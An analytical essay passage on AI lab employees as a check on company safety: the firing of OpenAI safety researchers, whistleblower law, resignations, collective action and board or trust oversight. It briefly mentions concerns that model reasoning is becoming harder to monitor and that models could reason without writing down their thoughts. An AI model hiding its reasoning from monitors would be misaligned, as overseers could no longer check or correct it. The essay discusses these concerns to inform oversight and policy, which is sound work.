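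The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak believed that OpenAI had fired him because he kept warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

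OpenAI could have had a genuine complaint about how the three employees handled information and still have been glad to lose them as critics. Staff who work with outside safety groups also have more chances to break a rule about outside contacts, so a company that enforced the rule evenly would still dismiss a disproportionate number of safety researchers.

How OpenAI treated other employees would be better evidence of its motives. Its investigators questioned people besides these three. If some of those others had used Signal in the same way, had never criticised the company and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would look much stronger. OpenAI's case would be stronger if it had dismissed uncritical employees for similar conduct. The messages may not settle the matter, because those that disappeared can't show whether the researchers leaked anything.

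### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

Suppose that before the dismissals, a colleague of the three thinks there is a 0.3 chance that raising a concern will change anything and a 0.2 chance of reprisal, and she would speak up. If the dismissals raise her estimate of reprisal to 0.35, the expected harm to her rises to 35, which outweighs the expected benefit, so she stays silent. This can happen even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals, because she doesn't know them.

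Wang drew the broadest lesson for employees still at the company: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, and he didn't say how many people had told him this. But if employees believe they might be next, that is enough for the dismissals to discourage them from speaking up.

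OpenAI reportedly fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Employees who hear only that critics keep losing their jobs may think reprisal more likely after each firing, even though they can't judge any of the cases.

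In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three researchers asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside ones. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thought a better early test was how OpenAI responded to another of their requests, for clear rules on working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". He also accepted that legal and ethical reasons might prevent OpenAI from fully explaining the dismissals.

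On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the members wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

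In the same letter, the lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the two employees had good reason to lower their estimate of p, whether or not anyone punished them. The account is also unusually direct evidence of production pressure, because the executives reportedly gave the schedule as their reason. OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers.

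On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet tested the state's allegations. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If that is true, investigators may depend heavily on employees to tell them what happened.

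### Where employees can take a concern

The nearest channel for an employee with a concern is usually the company's own. OpenAI publishes its policy on raising concerns and revised it in January 2026. Because the policy is public, outsiders can compare it with what the company does, and employees can read it without asking for a copy, which might attract attention. But a published policy doesn't guarantee that the people who receive a complaint will act on it.

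California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. A product engineer who discovered the same danger might not be protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

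According to Sayidali and colleagues, the danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Suppose a safety researcher thinks that poorly isolated AI agents could do $100 million of damage to another company. That falls below the threshold, so she would probably need to show that she was reporting a breach of SB 53, such as her company ignoring its own published safety framework.

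Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. If an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered a detriment, her employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. That would help in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the employees can't see the evidence against them. A danger is covered only if it involves a breach, but many could, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee in San Francisco might still find it hard to use European law against an American employer.

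The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more situations, protecting current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law on AI, security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

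Sayidali and colleagues favour the bill because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. Under it, the researcher worried about $100 million of damage would have a much better chance of protection. The bill also bars agreements, made before any dispute arises, that force employees into private arbitration. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Koch, one of the article's writers, founded AIWI, which campaigns for such laws.

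A draft House bill from June combines whistleblower protection with a three-year ban on state laws governing model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Its sponsors asked for comments before introducing it. Employees in California could end up with less protection if the ban displaced SB 53 and the federal protection were weaker.

Grassley's bill offers no financial reward. Beri and Baker propose giving whistleblowers a share of any fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already does this, paying 10–30%. A 30% share of a $1 million fine is $300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. At that rate, the fine would have to be nearly $7 million for the reward to match his equity.

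Protection and rewards do little to encourage an employee who doubts that anyone will act. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Most tips may have deserved no award, but Beri and Baker cite complaints that a team of 30–50 people is too small to sort through so many. An AI regulator would also need staff who can understand a failed safety test, and the insiders in AIWI's early survey doubted that regulators had such staff.

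### Confidentiality and its limits

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A rival that learned the design of a new model could save years of research. A leak could also harm the public if a less careful developer used the design to build something dangerous. Employees sometimes break the rules badly. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. He has not been convicted.

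Companies therefore have legitimate reasons to trace leaks, but the same methods can expose people trying to warn the public. In February 2026, according to AIWI, anonymous insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with internal messages and documents to identify who had access to the leaked information. An employee who knows about such a tool will think reprisal is more likely, even if she plans to speak anonymously.

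The secrets that companies most want to protect can also be the ones that matter most for safety. For example, a design that lets a model reason without writing down its thoughts could be very valuable to a competitor and also make the model much harder to control. Balesni tried to avoid this conflict by removing company secrets from his proposal, but employees and managers may disagree about how much detail is secret.

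Anthropic has set some limits in advance on what employees may disclose. In October 2026 it gave METR staff "employee-like access" and told employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, including model architectures. Employees can therefore know more easily what they may say, but they can't show METR a dangerous architecture. Someone else with technical knowledge and a duty of secrecy, such as a regulator, would have to review it.

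Suppose fixing a dangerous design is worth 100 units to the public. A competent regulator would have an 80% chance of getting the company to fix it, and reporting to the regulator would risk leaks that do 5 units of expected harm, for an expected net benefit of 75. A newspaper story would have a 90% chance of bringing about the fix, but it would reveal the design to everyone and do 60 units of harm, for an expected net benefit of 30. An employee who cares about the public should go to the regulator. If the regulator is so understaffed that it would succeed only 20% of the time, the expected net benefit of reporting to it falls to 15, and the newspaper becomes the better choice. So a company that wants to keep its secrets out of the press has its own reason to support a regulator that acts on employees' reports.

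## Resignations, who stays, and joint action by employees

An employee who doubts that speaking up will work can leave instead. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

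Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could quit, so a believable threat of exit can make voice more effective. But exit can also weaken voice. When the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their most demanding critics. An AI company could lose its most careful engineers in the same way.

### Three resignations in 2026

Some AI researchers publish their reasons for leaving. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 and wrote in The New York Times that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News. People tell ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and careers, and she argued that selling advertisements around those conversations would give OpenAI a reason to influence users in ways nobody yet understands. She thought the company might already be weakening its principles to keep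 people using the product for longer.

OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News' request for comment. When it announced its advertising plans in January, it promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. Hitzig's argument was about what the company would do once it depended on the income. Advertising can also pay for free access, which benefits the public, so the decision to sell advertising is weak evidence that OpenAI puts profit first. If OpenAI turned down a change that would raise advertising revenue but make users more dependent on ChatGPT, that would be stronger evidence about its priorities.

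Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in the same week to pursue poetry. His public letter said that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to let values truly govern actions. Scripps News' report includes no response from Anthropic. The letter was about much more than AI and did not identify a decision in which the company had put profit first, so colleagues could read it as a criticism of Anthropic or as a more personal reason to change his life.

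Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined earlier in 2026. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprints most of his explanation. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, in his view, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

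Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he thought its efforts were sincere. He left because he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. So he could have given Anthropic a high score for social responsibility on the Ethical Climate Questionnaire and still resigned.

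Anthropic did not immediately comment on Coxon's departure, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, but two of its employees did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and wasn't clearly on track to get one, though he also said the company was trying its best, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

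Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, said he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He did not say how much weight he gave to each of these motives.

The Irish Times reports that four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei accepted much of Coxon's case in the essay, though he did not present it as a reply.

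A commenter on the forum post *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* points out that Coxon's departure was useful partly because it prompted people who stayed to share their views. Hubinger and Marks might have said the same things at another time, but his resignation gave them an occasion to speak. If so, exit by one employee led to voice by others, the reverse of what happened in Hirschman's schools.

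Three people are a tiny fraction of the thousands who work at these companies, and journalists rarely write about someone who leaves for a better salary or a shorter commute. The resignations therefore show what some well-informed employees believed, but not how many people leave because of similar beliefs.

### How departures change who remains

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 400 of them, the critics, think profit dominates its decisions. Each year 20% of the remaining critics leave, compared with 8% of the remaining other employees. After one year, 320 critics and 552 others remain. After two years, 256 critics and about 508 others remain, so the critics' share has fallen from 40% to 33.5% although nobody has changed their mind.

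Hiring can speed this up. People who distrust a company are less likely to apply, so suppose only 20% of new employees think profit dominates. The table shows the critics' share if the company doesn't hire, if it replaces everyone who leaves, and if it hires enough to double in size every year.

| Hiring | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 36.7% | 33.5% |
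| Replaces those who leave | 40% | 34.6% | 30.1% |
| Doubles in size each year | 40% | 27.3% | 22.0% |

If the company only replaces those who leave, the critics' share of all employees will eventually settle at about 9%. That is lower than their 20% share of new employees because critics leave at a higher rate than everyone else.

In the company that doubles each year, the number of critics rises from 400 to about 880, while their share of the staff falls by nearly half. A journalist could find more critics than ever, and the chief executive could truthfully reply that they made up a smaller share of the staff. Neither fact would show whether the company had become more or less careful.

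The departure rates in the example are invented, but the result is realistic: about 76% of the original staff remain after two years. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Those figures predate the 2026 resignations and don't show why anyone left. To find out whether this kind of sorting is happening, a company would need to compare the survey answers of people who later left with the answers of those who stayed.

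Some departures also change the company that the employee joins. Coxon took his concerns from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Jan Leike had done after resigning in 2024. If careful people keep moving in that direction, the difference between the two companies' cultures will grow even if their executives behave identically. The public might benefit from having one very careful company, but it might be worse off if the company that most needed those people ends up with the most powerful model.

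### What students look for in an employer

People begin sorting themselves between employers before they start work. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked six considerations and could add one of their own.

| Consideration | Average rank (1 is most important) |
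|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Someone who ranks ethics low may still care about it. A student with debts, for example, may put pay first but refuse to work for an arms manufacturer. So the survey also covered five issues, such as military work and privacy, and whether respondents had applied to companies connected with the ones that troubled them. Those who had applied received examples of what the company had done, and only 55% of them said they would now be less likely to apply there.

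Their reasons resemble some that AI employees give. Some said somebody else would do the job anyway, or that every large company does something objectionable. Others thought managers or lawmakers were responsible. About a fifth of those who wouldn't change their decision said prestige and salary outweighed their concerns. Many were also desperate for work, which experienced AI researchers rarely are.

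The students underestimated how many others in their field shared their concerns. Thirty percent were concerned about their labour being used for military purposes, but on average they thought only 17% of the field was. For privacy, 22% were strongly concerned, but they expected only 1% of others to be. An employee who makes this mistake may keep quiet although many colleagues would agree with her.

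The study used a small sample of volunteers and measured applications to large technology companies in general, so it can't show what people who apply to Anthropic or OpenAI want. Those companies may attract applicants with unusually strong views about AI, both positive and negative.

### Pay, shares and self-persuasion

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in stages. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up shares that were worth $3 million when granted, or $9 million if their value has since tripled. That increase gives her a stronger financial reason to stay, even if her opinion of the company has worsened.

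Share sales, by contrast, can make it easier for employees who already own their shares to leave. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. An employee who has sold her shares can afford to quit, and she has less to lose if a safety problem hurts the company's value, so critics may also feel freer to speak. Anthropic's stock-market debut should eventually have similar effects as its employees become able to sell.

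Employees with a lot to lose might also talk themselves into believing that their company is acting well. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task had been enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough to justify the lie, while the people who received $1 had to find another way to feel comfortable about it.

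High pay doesn't automatically lead employees to persuade themselves that their employer is good. A researcher who admits that she works for the money doesn't need to think well of the company. A colleague who joined to protect the public and would be ashamed to stay for the money is under more pressure to think well of it, because he needs a better reason to stay. He can easily come to believe that his company is the most responsible one.

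Comments on the forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggest some ways to guard against this. Employees could live on much less than they earn, keep friends outside the company, and commit publicly to limits that, if crossed, would make them reconsider their job. Such limits are useful because employees set them before they have a reason to move them. A safety framework is meant to set limits in advance for a whole company.

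Sorting and self-persuasion can both reduce criticism, but a survey that follows individuals could distinguish between them. If 40% of the employees who stayed for two years were critical at the start and only 25% are critical now, some of them have changed their minds. They may have done so because managers behaved better, so researchers would also have to check what the company did in those two years.

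### The argument for staying

The usual argument for staying is about who would take the job next. One commenter on the forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone, but still advises worried researchers to stay, because their replacements would probably be almost as good at the work and care far less about the danger. The commenter adds that researchers who stay would still be there when many employees try to persuade their bosses to pause.

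On this view, an employee's contribution is the difference between what she does and what her replacement would do. Suppose a careful engineer finds six serious faults a year and her replacement would find four. If she leaves, two more faults a year go undetected. But if she is also better than her replacement at making models more powerful, her departure slows that work. A safety researcher may therefore have a good reason to stay that a pretraining researcher like Coxon lacks.

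An employee can also stay and refuse certain work. Another comment on *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* suggests that a company would probably sideline her rather than fire her, to avoid creating a martyr. She would keep her salary but lose the influence she stayed for.

The weakness of the argument about replacements is that employees at every company can make it equally well. People at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic can all believe that the public is safer with their company in front, but most of them must be wrong, since only one company can be the most responsible. This fits Coxon's description of Anthropic as a company whose staff race because they understand the danger.

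In *The Singularity Paradox*, his commentary on Coxon's post, Alberto describes two kinds of people inside AI companies. Some would rather do anything else, but they think AI will kill everyone without them. Others love the work and think AI will save everyone because of them. The two groups disagree about nearly everything, but both keep building new models.

A company can act irresponsibly even if nearly all its employees are responsible. Each employee sees only part of a project, and that part may look harmless. Employees who object strongly tend to leave, and the company replaces them with people who object less. Those who remain may all prefer a slower pace, but none of them can slow the company down alone.

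### Why refusing together is hard

Suppose ten engineers work on a project they would all like to stop. The company can manage without five of them but not without six. If at least six refuse to work on it, the project stops, which is worth 50 to each engineer, and nobody gets punished. If fewer refuse, the project continues and each person who refused loses promotions and goodwill worth 20.

Suppose an engineer thinks each of her nine colleagues has a 0.5 chance of refusing. The chance that exactly five of them refuse, so that her refusal stops the project, is about 0.25, which gives refusing an expected benefit of about 12. The chance that four or fewer refuse, so that she suffers without stopping the project, is 0.5, which gives refusing an expected loss of 10. She refuses because the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss.

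If she thinks each colleague has a 0.3 chance of refusing, her refusal has a probability of about 0.07 of deciding the matter and 0.90 of failing. Her expected benefit falls to about 4 and her expected loss rises to 18, so she keeps working. All ten may reason this way and finish a project that none of them wanted. In the survey, the students greatly underestimated how much people in their field cared, which suggests that this could easily happen.

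A letter that takes effect only when six people have signed it would solve most of this problem. Signing would carry no risk if too few colleagues joined, as long as managers didn't see the incomplete list. Even an ordinary open letter or group chat helps by showing people how many others agree with them.

### Google employees and Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video from drones. According to Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, they wrote an open letter, challenged managers at staff meetings and discussed possible protests in an online group. The letter asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. About 4,000 people signed it, roughly 5% of the 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen reportedly resigned.

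Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it dropped that commitment in 2025. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, so the employees had more effect on Google's conduct than on the military's capabilities.

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They feared the military would use the company's AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google still went ahead with a deal letting the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use". In May, Google DeepMind's staff in the UK voted to unionise, partly because of concern about military work.

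A much smaller share of employees signed the second letter: 600 of Alphabet's roughly 190,000, or about 0.3%. Google also had more to lose by refusing. The Maven contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. In 2026, several of Google's competitors signed similar classified deals, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. We can't tell from these two cases which of these differences mattered most.

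### The OpenAI letter of 2023

In the most successful joint action at a frontier AI company, employees sought the return of their chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. By 22 November, Altman was back and most of the members who had dismissed him had left the board.

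Many employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Suppose an employee owned $2 million of shares and thought Altman's return would raise the chance of selling them from 20% to 90%. His return would then raise her expected proceeds by $1.4 million. The sale went ahead after he came back.

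The signatories had reasons other than money to sign. Some admired Altman, and some thought the board had acted recklessly and explained itself badly. Others may have signed because nearly everyone around them had. In the letter, the signatories accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission and said it had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with that mission. A board whose duty was to humanity could defend that statement, but it would alarm employees.

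Comparing employees who owned many shares with recent recruits who owned few could help separate these motives. If both groups signed at the same rate and speed, money probably wasn't decisive. But because over 90% signed, any difference between the groups would be hard to detect.

The episode is important evidence about employees' leverage because the investors also favoured what the staff demanded. OpenAI's staff were almost unanimous, and they had the investors' support and another employer ready to hire them. Employees who asked for a six-month delay to a profitable model would probably have none of these advantages. Employees acting together can also favour the company's commercial interests over a board that claims to act for the public.

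### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical standards and oversight that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*). More than 1,100 people had signed by the time of that report, and Nolan reports more than 1,300.

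Nobody can calculate a meaningful share of staff from the total of 1,300, because the signatories worked for companies as different as Anthropic, Mistral, Google and Microsoft. Even if all of them had worked for Alphabet, they would have been less than 1% of its workforce, but they may include a large share of the researchers who know how to train a frontier model. A count of technical staff at each company would be much more useful.

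Senior leaders also signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) mentions support from vice presidents at Meta and Google. Their names made the statement harder for politicians to dismiss and safer for ordinary employees to sign. An employee's signature is therefore weaker evidence of her willingness to oppose her managers than a signature on the Maven letter was.

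According to Insider.gr, the statement asked governments for help because companies face intense competitive pressure. It did not threaten a strike or ask any company to slow down on its own. An executive could sincerely sign it and keep training models at full speed until governments acted.

The results so far are mixed. Nolan writes that growing concern was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, though both companies also had security incidents to investigate. The Irish Times reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei when he called for a slower pace in September. But on 28 August, a month after the statement appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

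### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The Irish Times reports that the group wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people considering leaving to ask how they could use their leverage by staying. The coalition has not said what share of any company's staff it represents, and it has not yet won any public concessions.

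Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published in November, argues for joint action by employees. Under US labour law, two or more employees who act together over their working conditions have some protection even without a recognised union. Employees could ask for whistleblower protection, outside audits or a properly staffed safety team. They could also ask for limits on AI systems that improve themselves, since such systems might replace the researchers.

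This protection doesn't cover strikes that have nothing to do with working conditions, so the company may fire those strikers. Even in a protected strike, it may hire replacements. The law also generally excludes supervisors, which could leave out senior researchers who manage a team. According to Astral Codex Ten, this matters little for top researchers, because each is worth tens of millions of dollars and is nearly impossible to replace.

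The proposal would also let employees at competing companies make agreements with one another. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to use a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because they think Anthropic will otherwise use it first. Organised employees at both companies could agree to refuse. This would weaken the excuse that a rival will do it anyway, although a third company could still go ahead. Astral Codex Ten also admits that such an agreement might be borderline legal.

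Organising could also appeal to employees who trust their managers. An executive's promise to pause at a certain level of danger is more believable when staff have said they will stop work if she breaks it.

Most technology workers have shown little interest in unions, however. Andrias reports that only 1.3% of workers in US professional and technical services belong to one, compared with 6% in the private sector. One common explanation is that they earn good salaries and see themselves as professionals on the same side as management. But many also chose their careers because they thought technology would benefit society, and Andrias argues they can feel deeply betrayed when an employer acts against that belief.

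### When employees have leverage

A company has a financial reason to give in to its employees if refusing would cost it more than the concession. Let n be the number of people who threaten to leave, R the cost of replacing each one, c the probability managers give to them carrying out the threat, and D the cost of doing what they ask. On this rough model, employees have enough leverage if

c × n × R > D

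Suppose replacing a leading researcher would cost a company $50 million, and researchers threaten to resign unless it accepts a delay that would cost $2 billion. If managers are certain the researchers would leave, more than 40 must join the threat for the expected cost of replacing them to exceed the cost of the delay. That number rises to more than 160 if managers see only a 25% chance that they would leave.

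| Action | Share of staff | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | About 5% of Alphabet | Cancel the project and never build technology for war | Google did not renew the contract |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Over 90% | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Altman returned within days |
| Google letter on classified work, 2026 | About 0.3% of Alphabet | Refuse classified work for the Pentagon | Google made the deal |
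| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Unknown, across many companies | Government support for tools to control the pace | Support from executives, no binding limit on pace |
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, 2026 | Unknown | Hold companies to their safety commitments | None public so far |

At OpenAI in 2023, n was nearly the whole company, and Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. At Google in 2018, a much smaller share was enough, probably because D was small. "Pacing the Frontier" contained no threat, so it could work only by persuasion.

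Employees can sometimes win an argument inside the company without a public letter. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such case, drawing on internal Slack messages. Neither side has much reason to publicise these wins, so they are easy to miss, and it is hard to judge how much influence employees normally have.

Only some employees have skills scarce enough to protect them if they protest. Technology companies have laid off close to 400,000 people since 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tech workers are fighting against Silicon Valley's AI push*, and the layoffs have made more employees interested in organising. But a company that is cutting jobs can more easily replace an ordinary engineer who protests. The employees with the strongest reason to organise for their own sake may therefore have the least leverage over how companies develop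 AI.

The leverage of top researchers may not last either. They are trying to build systems that can do AI research, and according to Astral Codex Ten, such systems could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027. If AI agents took over enough of the work to cut the cost of replacing a researcher from $50 million to $5 million, winning the same $2 billion delay would take more than 400 researchers instead of 40, and there may not be that many at any one company.

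## Ownership, oversight and company practices meant to protect the public interest

If employees lose their leverage, the public will depend more on whoever else can overrule a profitable decision. At an AI company, that could be a charity with power over the board, a committee of directors or a single executive. How they use that power also affects what employees believe about the company. An engineer who has seen a safety committee stop a launch knows more about the company's priorities than a colleague who has only read that the committee exists.

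For each arrangement, it matters who can overrule a decision, on what grounds, whether they have ever done so, and whether employees could tell.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation held shares worth about $130 billion and will receive more if the company's value reaches a set milestone, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades for AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

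The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have challenged the change but let it go ahead on conditions. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation appoints and can remove these directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

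This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who may balance profit against the public benefit. In the example of the launch, three months of testing would cost the company $50 million in sales and save the public $200 million of expected harm, so a director who must consider only the mission should wait. But much depends on what counts as a safety question, and the decision to put advertising in ChatGPT probably doesn't, even if the advertising slowly harms some users.

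The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company it oversees. A 10% fall in the value of its original stake would cost it $13 billion, about half of the $25 billion it has promised for health research and for protecting society from AI risks. So even directors who care only about the public could worry about the cost of a delay. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so they would partly have been overruling themselves.

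OpenAI's earlier board used its strongest power in 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman, but opposition from staff and investors forced it to reinstate him within days. Employees who remember this may doubt that any OpenAI board would defy management again, whatever its legal powers.

The safety committee does not appear to have publicly blocked a release. It may be weak, or it may not have needed to act. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the committee is independent and would block one launch in ten, and a 50% chance that it would never defy management. After 20 launches without a block, she should lower the chance that it is independent to 11%. If she expects an independent committee to block only one launch in 100, she should lower it only to 45%.

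OpenAI could help employees judge the committee's independence by telling them when it delays or changes a release. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, for example, would be good evidence of that independence if employees knew the committee had forced it, but not if executives made the decision on their own.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives power over its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. In 2023, Anthropic said the trustees would be able to select and remove a growing share of its directors, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic must also notify the trustees of actions that could significantly alter the company. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic.

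The trust has used its power to choose directors, including the technology executives Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. But this power is a slow way to stop a launch. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive, and by then the model might have been on sale for weeks.

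The trustees can exert influence earlier, though. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic had committed to consult the trust on changes to its safety framework and to send it deployment decisions, with the supporting safety reports, before going ahead. Ten of the 12 companies in their study described no oversight body outside the board. But employees would find it hard to know whether the trustees had ever objected, because Anthropic announces new trustees but doesn't publish the trust's advice.

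A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, which protects the trust from a disgruntled minority. This protection is weakest when shareholders are nearly unanimous, and they are most likely to agree when the trustees are preventing them from making a great deal of money.

### AI units inside ordinary companies

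Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to ordinary for-profit companies. Directors of such companies can still choose safety over profit, because American courts rarely second-guess a business decision made in good faith. The founders of both parent companies control most of the votes, so they can ignore impatient investors. But no trust or foundation can make either company choose safety, so employees have to rely on the founders' intentions.

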